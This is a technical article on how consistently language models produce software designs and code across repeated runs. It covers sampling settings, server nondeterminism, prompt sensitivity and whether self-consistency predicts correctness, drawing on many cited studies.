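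Groups can produce similar results even when their individual members often disagree. Suppose 60% of the analysts in every group notice a particular concept. The groups' rates are identical, but two analysts chosen at random both notice the concept only 36% of the time, and one notices it without the other 48% of the time. Likewise, two models can each include `Fine` in 60% of their runs and still differ in almost half of the comparisons between a single run of each.

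In *Exploring Actions, Interactions and Challenges in Software Modelling Tasks* (2024), students drew different designs for the same function, such as creating a profile in an app, and worked at different levels of detail. The inconsistency was more evident in sequence diagrams, which show the messages that objects exchange over time, than in class diagrams. Students used varying terms for both the messages and the objects in their sequence diagrams. This resembles the pattern in LLM designs, where the parts of a system are more stable than the interactions between them.

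*Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (2025) compared the diversity of user stories, short statements of what a user wants from a system, written by students and by LLMs. The students' stories had a diversity of 98.58%, far higher than any LLM's. Much of that may be diversity of wording, and students are not expert designers, so the figure is weak evidence of how much experts' class diagrams would overlap. It does suggest that LLM runs can agree closely because they produce a narrower range of answers than people would.

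People also disagree when they judge finished work. Nakashima and colleagues had two human evaluators rate taxonomies for qualities such as clarity and overlap between categories. Their agreement, measured with Gwet's AC2, was 0.59 on the first dataset and ranged from 0.40 to 0.76 on the other seven. AC2 corrects for chance agreement and works better than kappa when most ratings are the same. One expert's verdict on a disputed class may therefore not match another's.

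A human reference can also be weaker than a generated design. In the study by Albuquerque and colleagues, six experts rated microservice architectures without knowing the source of each. The architectures that o3 produced when given an example received higher average ratings than the implemented references on nearly every criterion. The implementations may have omitted some requirements for practical reasons.

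These studies show that human designs vary, but they do not report a Jaccard similarity or kappa for experts that could be compared with an LLM's score. A team can measure its own agreement by having three or four designers work separately from the same requirements, with the same instructions about notation and level of detail that the model received. The team then compares their designs using the matching rule it applied to the model's. If the mean similarity is 0.55 among the designers' designs and 0.85 among the model's runs, the model's designs vary less than the team's. The next step is to look for options that several designers chose but the model never did.

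## How prompts and sampling settings change agreement

An agreement score depends on the prompt and sampling settings as well as the model. For example, a team might find that its model's designs vary less from run to run than its designers' work varies from person to person, then find the opposite with the same model after raising the temperature or removing a list of classes from the prompt.

### Temperature

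To choose the next token, a model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose a model is about to name the class for library borrowers. It has three single-token options, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | `Member` | `Borrower` | `Patron` | Chance that two runs match |
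|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 56% | 29% | 15% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% | 99% |

The scores are the same in every row, so agreement rises from 51% to 99% as the temperature falls from 1.0 to 0.2 only because the software draws the less likely names less often. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead.

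A low temperature can also hide a design alternative. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model puts the bank's interest calculation in `SavingsAccount` 60% of the time and in a separate `InterestPolicy` class 40% of the time, and that the choice depends on one token. The probability that ten runs all use `SavingsAccount` is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. At a temperature of 0.1, the odds in favor of `SavingsAccount` rise from 1.5 to 1 to 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1, and the probability that all ten runs agree on it rises to 84%. A reviewer who saw only those ten matching designs would not know that the model uses `InterestPolicy` 40% of the time at a temperature of 1.

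### Top-p and seeds

Top-p removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The software keeps tokens in order from most to least probable until their total probability reaches *p*. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so with a top-p of 0.5 the model can choose only A or B. For the three class names at a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.9 removes `Patron` and raises the chance of a match from 51% to 61%. For the interest calculation, a top-p of 0.5 removes `InterestPolicy`, so every run agrees.

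A *seed* is the starting number for the random number generator used for the draws. The same seed and the same probabilities should produce the same text. But *How Repeated Runs Expose Instability Hidden by a Single Demo*, a newsletter article by tairc on evaluating AI, reports that Google Cloud describes repeating output with a fixed seed as a best effort, not a guarantee.

Fixing the seed is usually a mistake when measuring run-to-run agreement because, if it works, every run produces the same output. Using a different seed for each run and recording it keeps the runs independent and gives other people a chance to reproduce them. A fixed seed also does not remove chance from a comparison of two prompts. Changing a word changes the token probabilities, so the same random numbers can select different tokens.

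### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

At a temperature of zero, the model makes no random draws, so any remaining variation has to come from the calculation of the scores. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model adds up many more numbers for each token. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the model then generates the rest of the design from a different token.

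On a shared service, the order of the additions depends partly on other people's requests. Servers process requests together in batches, and *CoRun* (2026) explains that they add and remove requests between steps to use the hardware more efficiently. Batch size can affect how *kernels*, the routines that run on the graphics processors (GPUs), divide up their sums. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that a kernel can be deterministic in isolation and still give a request a different result in a different batch. The company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as a primary reason that most LLM services appear nondeterministic to users.

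Hardware can also change a model's output. In a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, summarised by tairc, the models always took the most probable token, but changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU generation could still alter the output. In one configuration, accuracy differed by up to 9% and response length by about 9,000 tokens. Another 2025 study, by Atil and colleagues, ran five models ten times on each of eight tasks with settings that should have been deterministic, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

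Providers can also update a model without changing its name. Runs from a single afternoon are less likely to span an update than runs spread over several months. When a study compares two prompts, alternating between them prevents an update from affecting only one.

Engineers can remove the effect of batching by using *batch-invariant* kernels, which are slower but give a request the same result whatever the size of the batch and the request's position in it. *LLM-42* (2026) credits the approach to Thinking Machines Lab and reports that two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted it. In its test, a server produced 845 tokens a second for ten ordinary requests. When an eleventh request needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to about 415.

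*CoRun* proposes a solution with less overhead. Most of the ordinary kernels it examined give a request the same result at any position in a batch, as long as the batch keeps the same shape. The system therefore controls batch shape and changes only the few operations for which position matters. Still, tairc notes that vLLM's reproducibility controls apply only to the same hardware and vLLM version.

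Deterministic output is useful for reproducing a published run or tracing the cause of a difference, but it is not evidence that a design is reliable. At a temperature of zero, a fully deterministic server has 100% run-to-run agreement by construction. *Stochastic CHAOS* argues against deterministic inference more broadly, on the grounds that variability in a model's answers is valuable. A team can produce varied designs that other people can reproduce exactly by combining deterministic kernels with several recorded seeds.

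### Which models still accept these settings

Many current models no longer let users set the temperature. The table is based on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) and Kimi's *Model Parameter Reference*. Its Gemini entry comes from a blog post by the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, who cites Google's migration guide.

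| Model | Temperature and top-p |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | Available only at a reasoning effort of `none` |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Developers should omit them; some values return an error |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Can return an error |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Still accepts non-default values |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | No effect, but the request remains valid |
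| Kimi K2.6 | Fixed by the provider |

The Gemini behaviour is the easiest to miss because it produces no error message. A researcher who requested five different temperatures would get five sets of runs at the same setting and might conclude that temperature makes no difference.

Restrictions like these already affect published comparisons. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* planned 48 configurations (six models, two prompting methods and four temperatures) and ran each ten times, for 480 attempts in total. GPT-5-mini ran only at its default temperature of 1, so only 42 of the configurations were distinct. GPT-5.2 accepted a temperature setting only with its built-in reasoning turned off, while Gemini Pro 3 would not run without reasoning. Two models can therefore both run at temperature zero while only one of them uses reasoning.

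For many leading models, the main setting researchers can still vary is reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. Anthropic sets the default to medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and high for Claude Fable 5.2, so comparing the two at their defaults also compares two levels of effort. Researchers who need to control temperature, seeds and batching can run a model with downloadable weights on their own hardware.

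### Early measurements with ChatGPT

*An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that temperature affects generated code. The researchers requested five Python programs for each of 829 problems from CodeContests, APPS and HumanEval. They measured semantic similarity by whether the programs gave the same outputs on tests, syntactic similarity by the overlap in their text, and structural similarity by comparing their syntax trees.

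At the default temperature of 1, GPT-3.5 wrote five programs for each problem. For 76% of the CodeContests problems, 51% of the APPS problems and 48% of the HumanEval problems, there was no test on which all five gave the same output. One faulty program is enough to cause this. If four programs are identical and the fifth always crashes, the five have no output in common, although six of the ten pairs match perfectly. Ouyang and colleagues' interpretation of the result as completely different behaviour is therefore too strong. On HumanEval, all five programs agreed on 39% of outputs on average, compared with 67% for pairs.

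Lowering the temperature made the CodeContests programs much more alike without making them noticeably more correct:

| Temperature | Outputs equal in all five programs | Outputs equal in a pair | Text similarity | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9% | 27% | 0.22 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 37% | 0.33 | 16% |
| 0 | 37% | 59% | 0.61 | 15% |

Structural similarity rose too, but the published figures are hard to interpret. At a temperature of zero, one structural score averages 0.50 when each program is compared with the first of the five and 0.74 over all pairs. Repeated runs are interchangeable, so the two averages should be close, as they are for text similarity.

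Temperature hardly changed the agreement between GPT-4's programs. All five programs agreed on 35% of CodeContests outputs at a temperature of 1 and 37% at 0, and text similarity was 0.61 at both. These results are so close that it would be worth checking whether the setting took effect.

A further test generated all five programs from a single request instead of five separate ones. At a temperature of zero, these programs were virtually identical. This fits the batching explanation, because programs from one request are likely to share the same server conditions, but the study did not test that explanation. Multiple answers from one request can therefore show less variation than a user would see across separate requests.

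Ouyang and colleagues found that longer problem descriptions tended to produce less similar text and structure, and more bugs. They suspect that long descriptions make the requirements harder to understand, but they report only a correlation. Problems with long descriptions may be harder, and the harder problems in the study also produced less similar text. To find out whether length itself matters, researchers would have to compare short and long descriptions of the same problem.

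The study also tried two other prompts. One asked for concise code, and the other asked for step-by-step reasoning before the code. They made little clear difference at a temperature of 1, but did at zero:

| Prompt | Outputs equal in a pair | Text similarity | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise code | 63% | 0.70 | 16% |
| Basic | 59% | 0.61 | 15% |
| Reasoning first | 50% | 0.38 | 19% |

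The prompt that produced the least agreement also produced slightly better code than any other prompt, so a developer who chose a prompt by its agreement score would have rejected it.

Later models also varied at a temperature of zero. In *Measuring Determinism in Large Language Models for Software Code Review*, Klishevich, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues (2025) had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, review 70 changes to Java programs. They ran each prompt five times, each time in a fresh context, and every model's reviews varied to some degree. Like designs, code reviews depend on judgement and have no test suite.

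### Prompt changes that preserve the meaning

A good design should not depend on whether the requirements are written as paragraphs or bullet points, or on whether fines are listed before reservations. Repeating one prompt cannot reveal this dependence because every run uses the same wording and order.

Chua, Lwin and Soremekun (2026), in *MuCoCo*, systematically tested whether models answer coding questions consistently when the program in the question is altered without changing what it does. For example, their tool renames variables, replaces a `for` loop with a `while` loop, or writes 5 as 4 + 1. It then compares a model's answers to the original and altered questions, and counts them as inconsistent if one is right and the other wrong, if they fail different tests, or if only one is valid.

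Across seven models and about 148,000 tests, 14.8% of pairs were inconsistent. The rate was 27% for writing code and 7% for working out a program's input from its output. The effect of each type of change also depended on the task. On multiple-choice questions, altering the logic produced inconsistent answers 38.5% of the time, compared with 10% for renaming.

GPT-5 had the lowest inconsistency rate, at 2.9%, and LLaMA-3.1 the highest, at 21.2%. Much of this gap reflects accuracy, because two correct answers are always consistent. If a model is right with probability *a* and its two answers are independent, the probability that exactly one is right is 2*a*(1 − *a*). That is 8% for GPT-5, which was right 96% of the time, and 50% for LLaMA-3.1, which was right half the time. The observed rates are 37% and 42% of these expected rates, so the two models look much more similar after this correction.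 The correction is rough because the observed rates also include pairs that failed in different ways.

When a question is altered, part of the difference between the original and new answers is ordinary variation between runs, as in comparisons between models. Repeated runs of the original question measure this variation. If two answers to the original question differ 10% of the time, and answers to the original and altered questions differ 15% of the time, the alteration accounts for only about 5 percentage points.

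Changes that preserve a program's behaviour can still remove information. In one test, a tool replaced the names in a function with random letters, so that `text` became `TYesQRBm`. The program runs the same, but a reader can no longer tell from the name that the variable holds text. A design prompt that called a library's members "party type 7" would lose information in the same way. A paraphrase is a fair test only if a person could recover the same requirements from it.

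How a prompt divides up the work can have a large effect even when the task stays the same. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* asked models to analyse government appointment records in five steps, using either a single script or a separate script for each step. Gemini Flash 3 completed every run with the single script. With separate scripts it completed none, because it handled file paths incorrectly at the second step.

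Among the runs that finished, differences tended to start where the instructions didn't specify a step, such as how to break ties in sorting or how to treat missing values. Small choices in preparing the data led to separate clusters of results. Most runs found no statistically significant relationship, but a few could have led an analyst to conclude that there was one. Requirements documents leave similar gaps, and a model may fill them differently in each run without mentioning it.

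### Prompt changes that add information

Examples, naming rules and lists of classes also change agreement, partly by making choices for the model. If a prompt for the library lists `Member`, `Book`, `Loan` and `Fine` and forbids other classes, the runs that obey will show 100% agreement on classes, but they provide no evidence about whether the library needs a `Copy` class.

| Change to the library prompt | What it settles |
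|---|---|
| Reordering the requirements | Nothing |
| "Call anyone who borrows a `Member`" | A name |
| An example design with a `Copy` class | Possibly whether to separate titles from copies |
| A fixed list of classes | Which classes exist |
| "The library may own several copies of a title" | A fact about the library |

Naming rules are the least troublesome because they can make designs easier to match without changing what they represent. Treating `Borrower` as `Member` raised the mean similarity of the five library designs from 0.56 to 0.66, and a naming rule in the prompt could have had the same effect.

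Examples are harder to assess because models may copy parts of them, and the choice of examples can also affect the results. In research that tairc summarises, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 answered questions from three benchmarks eight times, with a different set of examples in the prompt each time. The best and worst runs differed by up to 12 percentage points. To check for this effect in designs, a team can run the same requirements with two sets of examples. If agreement is high within each set but low between them, the examples are shaping the designs. In Iftikhar and Rausch's study of 540 diagrams, Claude's stability index rose with design rules and worked examples, possibly in part because the examples shaped the designs.

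Facts from the customer belong in the prompt because they improve the specification. For example, if the customer confirms that the library owns several copies of some titles, stating this should legitimately raise agreement on `Copy`. A class list from the prompt's author, however, replaces part of the model's answer with the author's.

When a prompt has to supply some elements, the simplest remedy is to leave those elements out of the score. Suppose two designs each have ten classes, six from the prompt and four that the model chose, and share only one of the chosen classes. Their Jaccard similarity is 7/13 (0.54) over all the classes but 1/7 (0.14) over the classes the model chose.

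An extreme case is to give the model a complete design and ask only for code. *Is there a future for models in the LLM era?* (Calamo, Mecella and Snoeck, 2026) starts from eight business cases with expert UML diagrams. A conventional generator turns each diagram into a Java application, and LLM agents then rewrite the application with newer technology. Because the tests come from the original diagram, the researchers can report pass^k for repeated attempts. They also compare results with and without the diagram as input.

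A high pass^k in this setting would show that the agents reliably preserve a given design, but not that they could produce it or that it is right. The tests check only properties in the diagram, such as attributes, multiplicities and changes of state. If the diagram lacked a class that the business needed, code that also lacked it could pass every test. The requirements are also unusually clear, because teachers had used the cases for more than ten years and refined the text until it specified the intended model unambiguously. Agreement would probably be lower with a typical customer's first draft.

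### A sensitivity check

A sensitivity check measures how much an agreement score depends on the wording, settings and model. The basic method is to combine every wording with every setting and model, and run each combination several times. Four wordings, two settings, three models and five runs make 120 designs for one set of requirements. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write the wordings. Vary the phrasing, order and format as real users might, and have a second person confirm that no version adds or omits a requirement.
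2. Choose the settings. Use ones that take effect in every model, such as two levels of reasoning effort. If only some models accept a temperature, analyse its effect within those models.
3. Fix the matching rule and the list of elements before generating any designs.
4. Run the combinations in random order, each in a new session. Record the exact model name, date, full prompt, settings and any seed, and keep the failed runs.
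5. Split the variation among wordings, settings, models and repeated runs.
6. Report the range of agreement, with the number of conditions behind it.

Prompts that add examples or class lists belong in a separate comparison from paraphrased prompts, because mixing the two would combine the effect of new information with the effect of wording.

The split in step 5 is easiest to see for one element. Suppose two models each generate ten designs from each of two wordings of the library requirements, all at the same sampling setting. The table shows how often the designs include `Copy`.

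| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Mean | 50% | 70% | 60% |

For an element that is either present or absent, the variance is *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of runs that include it. Overall, this is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, and it divides into four parts:

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
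| Model | Variance of 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.04 | 17% |
| Wording | Variance of 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.01 | 4% |
| Model and wording together | Variance of the four cells, 0.06, minus the two rows above | 0.01 | 4% |
| Repeated runs | Mean of *f*(1 − *f*) in the four cells | 0.18 | 75% |

Most of the variation in this example is between runs of the same request. The third row of the split exists because the wording affected model A but not model B. These shares are estimates, and with ten runs per cell, chance alone would contribute about 0.005 to each of the first three rows, so the wording effect of 0.01 could easily be an accident. More runs would help to show whether these two wordings differ in their effect, but a claim about wordings in general would require testing more wordings. With a second setting, the same method adds a row for the setting and rows for its combinations with the model and the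 wording.

For whole designs, it is simpler to group the pairs by what they have in common. With three models, four prompt wordings, one sampling setting and five runs of each combination, there are 60 designs, which form 1,770 pairs. The similarities below are invented to show the format.

| Pairs | Number | Mean Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same wording | 120 | 0.80 |
| Same model, different wordings | 450 | 0.74 |
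| Different models, same wording | 300 | 0.62 |
| Different models, different wordings | 900 | 0.58 |

As with the library designs, the separate means are more informative than the mean over all pairs, which would be 0.64. It is therefore better to report the range, 0.58 to 0.80, along with the four rows it comes from. A team that will always use the same model and prompt can rely on the first row. If its members write their own prompts, the second row is closer to the agreement they will see.

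Settings need their own rows because the user chooses them. If the value in the first row is 0.80 at the default temperature and 0.97 near zero, reporting only 0.97 would hide most of the alternatives. For models that accept a temperature of zero, runs at that setting also help identify the cause of the variation. Any variation that remains at zero comes from batching, hardware or model updates, and rewriting the requirements is unlikely to remove it completely.

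## Whether agreement between runs of one model predicts correctness

A sensitivity check shows which parts of a design stay the same across runs, wordings and settings, but not whether those parts are right. Developers who trust the stable parts are relying on an idea called *self-consistency*. The term originally meant a method of sampling many answers from one model and keeping the most common, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022 for problems that a model reasons through in writing before it answers. It now also means the share of runs that give the most common answer. In an early result reported in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), keeping the most common of 40 answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

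### When repetition helps and when it does harm

The hypothesis behind self-consistency is that a model able to solve a task gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. The right answer can then win a vote without a majority. If a model is right 30% of the time and gives no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right answer will usually win a vote over many runs, but if it gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, that answer will usually win instead. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as the number of runs grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the most probable answer wins whether or not it is right.

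The table shows the effect when a question has two possible answers and the model gives one of them 60% of the time. Each column gives the chance that a majority vote is right.

| Runs | The more probable answer is right | The more probable answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Someone who sees only the votes cannot tell which column applies, because the split is about 60 to 40 in both. Bay and Yearick (2026) conclude in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the vote settles within a few dozen samples, and that more samples only make the same answer more likely to win. Voting can also discard a right answer. In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026), on 6.6% of problems the model produced the right answer at least once, but a wrong answer outvoted it.

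Design elements are a harder case than arithmetic, where wrong runs can give many different answers. A run either includes a class or omits it, so all the runs that are wrong about that class agree with each other. Majority voting will keep a necessary class only if the model includes it in more than half of its runs.

The result of a vote also depends on which answers count as the same. Suppose the library needs a class for borrowers, and 30% of runs call it `Member`, 25% call it `Borrower` and 45% omit it. If only identical names count as the same, omission gets the most votes. If `Member` and `Borrower` count as the same class, including it wins by 55% to 45%. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) shows more generally that merging equivalent answers can turn a vote that amplifies errors into one that reduces them.

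### An audit of agreement as a confidence score

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested how well agreement predicts a correct answer. In a graduate course, 53 participants sampled answers from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 family to questions from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each participant drew 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1, for 265,000 answers in total. For each set of 50, Ding compared the share that gave the most common answer with whether that answer was correct.

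Across 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA, where 0 means no relationship. One likely reason for the difference is that wrong answers can vary more on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, than on GPQA, which has four. If so, the correlation for design elements, which have two options, should be closer to that for GPQA.

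On GPQA, gpt-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the questions where at least 80% of its answers agreed. The next table compares this figure with the error rate for all questions. Its last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | Wrong among all | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 50% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 62% | 36% | 48% | 68% |
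| gpt-4.1-mini, reasoning first | 59% | 28% | 42% | 62% |
| gpt-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% | 65% |

Accepting only high-agreement answers would have lowered gpt-4.1's error rate only from 52% to 48%, because high agreement was so common that it did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The same rule would have lowered gpt-4.1-mini's error rate from 42% to 28% when the prompt asked for reasoning first.

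Many of these errors also persisted when the prompt changed. The runners wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of GPQA questions, every runner who tested gpt-4.1 got a wrong answer with high agreement. Ding cautions that a few questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

Some of the agreement came from an option's position rather than its content. Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions and found that gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, while gpt-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. The most common answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of gpt-4.1-mini's questions and 56% of gpt-4.1's. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. With 48 questions, the margins of error on the accuracy figures are wide. Runs could agree on a software design for a similar reason if the model favours whichever alternative the requirements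 mention first, which is a reason to vary the order of the alternatives in a sensitivity check.

A smaller check on three of Anthropic's Claude models used 48 GPQA questions, each sampled ten times. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, the most of the three, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of such answers were wrong, and the rank correlation was 0.74, higher than any in the main study. Agreement can therefore be a fairly good signal of correctness for one model and a poor one for another from the same company. Ding calls this check exploratory, partly because it did not control the temperature.

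Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation, a rule that stopped once a consensus had formed used an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, with the same 60.3% error rate. Further samples would rarely have changed the vote, so stopping early saves money, but it doesn't correct a wrong consensus.

Ding did not test code or open-ended generation. The main study used older models without built-in reasoning and did not record their exact versions. A repeat on 48 questions, with versions recorded, again found more agreement between runs of gpt-4.1 than between runs of gpt-4.1-mini, although both models were 48% accurate.

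### Errors that every run repeats

Built-in reasoning makes errors rarer but more likely to repeat. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else. On GPQA, turning reasoning on raised the probability that two wrong answers to the same question matched from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. This probability rose in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five benchmarks. Reasoning also cut the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. A developer who switches to a reasoning model can therefore expect fewer errors, but repeated runs will expose a smaller share of those that remain.

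*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted the questions on which a model's 15 samples and its temperature-zero output all expressed the same wrong answer. On a set of science questions, these errors stayed level or became slightly more common as models grew, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer.

Tan and colleagues also tested *semantic entropy*, which groups answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that repeated. The second result follows largely from how the researchers selected the errors, because if every sample has the same meaning, entropy is at its minimum and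 a right answer cannot score lower.

Agreement can also be stronger evidence at a higher temperature. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked each question in a general-knowledge benchmark ten times and called a model consistent if at least nine answers were the same.

| Model | Temperature | Questions answered consistently | Right among those |
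|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 53% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 11% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.3 | 96% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.0 | 87% | 88% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.3 | 99% | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.0 | 98% | 71% |

For the first two models, raising the temperature eliminated some of the weaker agreement, and a larger share of the remaining consistent answers were correct. Mixtral barely changed. It was consistent on nearly every question, so its consistency was almost no help in identifying the 29% of those answers that were wrong.

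### Coding agents that repeat a wrong fix

Coding agents are LLMs that work in steps, running commands and editing files. SWE-bench tests them on real bugs from open-source projects and uses each project's own tests to check the fixes. In *Consistency Amplifies*, Mehta (2026) ran three models five times on each of ten SWE-bench tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet varied least between runs and fixed the bug in 58% of them. GPT-5 was second on both measures, with 32% fixed, and Llama 3.1 70B varied most and fixed 4%. Yet 71% of Claude's failures (15 of 21 runs, the equivalent of three tasks) came from making the same wrong assumption in every run of a task.

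Mehta later expanded the study to 50 tasks and four models in *Confident and Wrong*. The last column below gives the share of each model's failed runs that came from tasks where all five runs submitted a fix and none passed the tests.

| Model | Variation in number of steps | Similarity of fixes | Runs that fixed the bug | Failures from tasks with five wrong fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 18% | 0.13 | 65% | 40% |
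| GPT-5 | 30% | 0.29 | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 0.42 | 50% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 0.31 | 18% | 80% |

The link between consistency and accuracy depends on how consistency is measured. Claude had the highest success rate, and its number of steps varied the least between runs, but its fixes were the least similar. Gemini's number of steps varied more than GPT-5's, but Gemini fixed more bugs.

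Five wrong fixes for the same bug may contain different mistakes, so Mehta compared their code. GPT-5's repeated failures had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.36, compared with 0.05 for fixes to unrelated bugs. This is weak evidence of a shared mistake, because two attempts at the same bug tend to edit the same code even if they go wrong in different ways. A bug in the astronomy library Astropy provides more convincing evidence. Fixing it required removing an automatic data conversion, but all five Claude runs kept the conversion and added a warning about it. GPT-5 made the same mistake and also failed all five times.

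Asking the agent to explain the bug before editing barely changed the success rate, which went from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude and from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5. If the agent has misread the bug, its explanation may repeat the misreading.

Agreement predicted correctness better in a companion study of agents that answer questions by searching for facts. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta tested four models on 200 questions in 8,000 runs. Accuracy was 82–87% on questions where a model's runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41–65% where they followed four or more. Easy questions can produce both agreement and right answers, but the gap remained after controls for difficulty. Consistency detected failures with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78.

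Some kinds of agreement seem to predict correctness better than others. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that used the same tools in the same order from run to run were more likely to succeed, while variation in the details they passed to those tools had no significant effect. Agreement on a design's main structure may similarly be more informative than agreement on details such as attribute names, but that would need to be tested separately.

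### Predicting errors in code without tests

The measure called incoherence, from Valentin and colleagues, is the probability that two generated programs give different outputs for the same input. Because at least one of two differing programs must be wrong when only one output is right, incoherence is at most the sum of their two error probabilities:

incoherence ≤ 2 × error

This bound can be far below the real error rate. On MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, average incoherence across 16 models was 0.12, which implies an average error of at least 6%. The actual average was 30%. When the sampled programs never differed, the average error was still 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. Errors were less likely when the programs agreed, but on MBPP the rate was only about a third lower.

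More programs and a higher temperature both revealed more errors. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs revealed 40% of the tasks that had errors, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%. With ten programs, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased the share from 54% to 81%.

*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) calculates semantic entropy over groups of functionally equivalent programs and withholds an answer if the entropy is above a threshold. The best measure in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* also accounts for how much the programs differ. It compares each sampled program with the first and averages the share of inputs on which they differ. Suppose six of ten programs, including the first, behave identically, three differ from them on a tenth of the inputs, and one differs on every input.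 The score is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.13. If all four had differed on every input, it would be 0.4.

The study compared several measures on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, using four models:

| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance from the first program | 0.81–0.84 |
| Distance over all pairs | 0.79–0.83 |
| Semantic entropy, with groups judged by an LLM | 0.61–0.69 |
| Incoherence | 0.53–0.69 |

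The low score for incoherence is surprising because, apart from the treatment of crashes, the distance over all pairs is half of incoherence as Valentin and colleagues define it. Halving a score does not change its AUROC, so the gap between the two measures may come mostly from how the study ran each method.

BigCodeBench is closer to software design because its tasks often allow several valid outputs, which also makes disagreement a weaker sign of error. With programs grouped by whether they met conditions in the specification, the best AUROC on this benchmark fell to 0.67.

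A model's errors may recur on every run or appear only occasionally, and invented package names include both kinds. Generated code sometimes imports a software package that does not exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under that name. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) reran 500 prompts that had produced invented packages, ten times each. Of the invented names, 43% came back in all ten runs and 39% in none. Comparing runs would expose many of the names that did not come back, but would make the names that always came back look reliable. Checking the package registry would catch both, except for names that someone has already registered.

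### Testing the signal on a team's own designs

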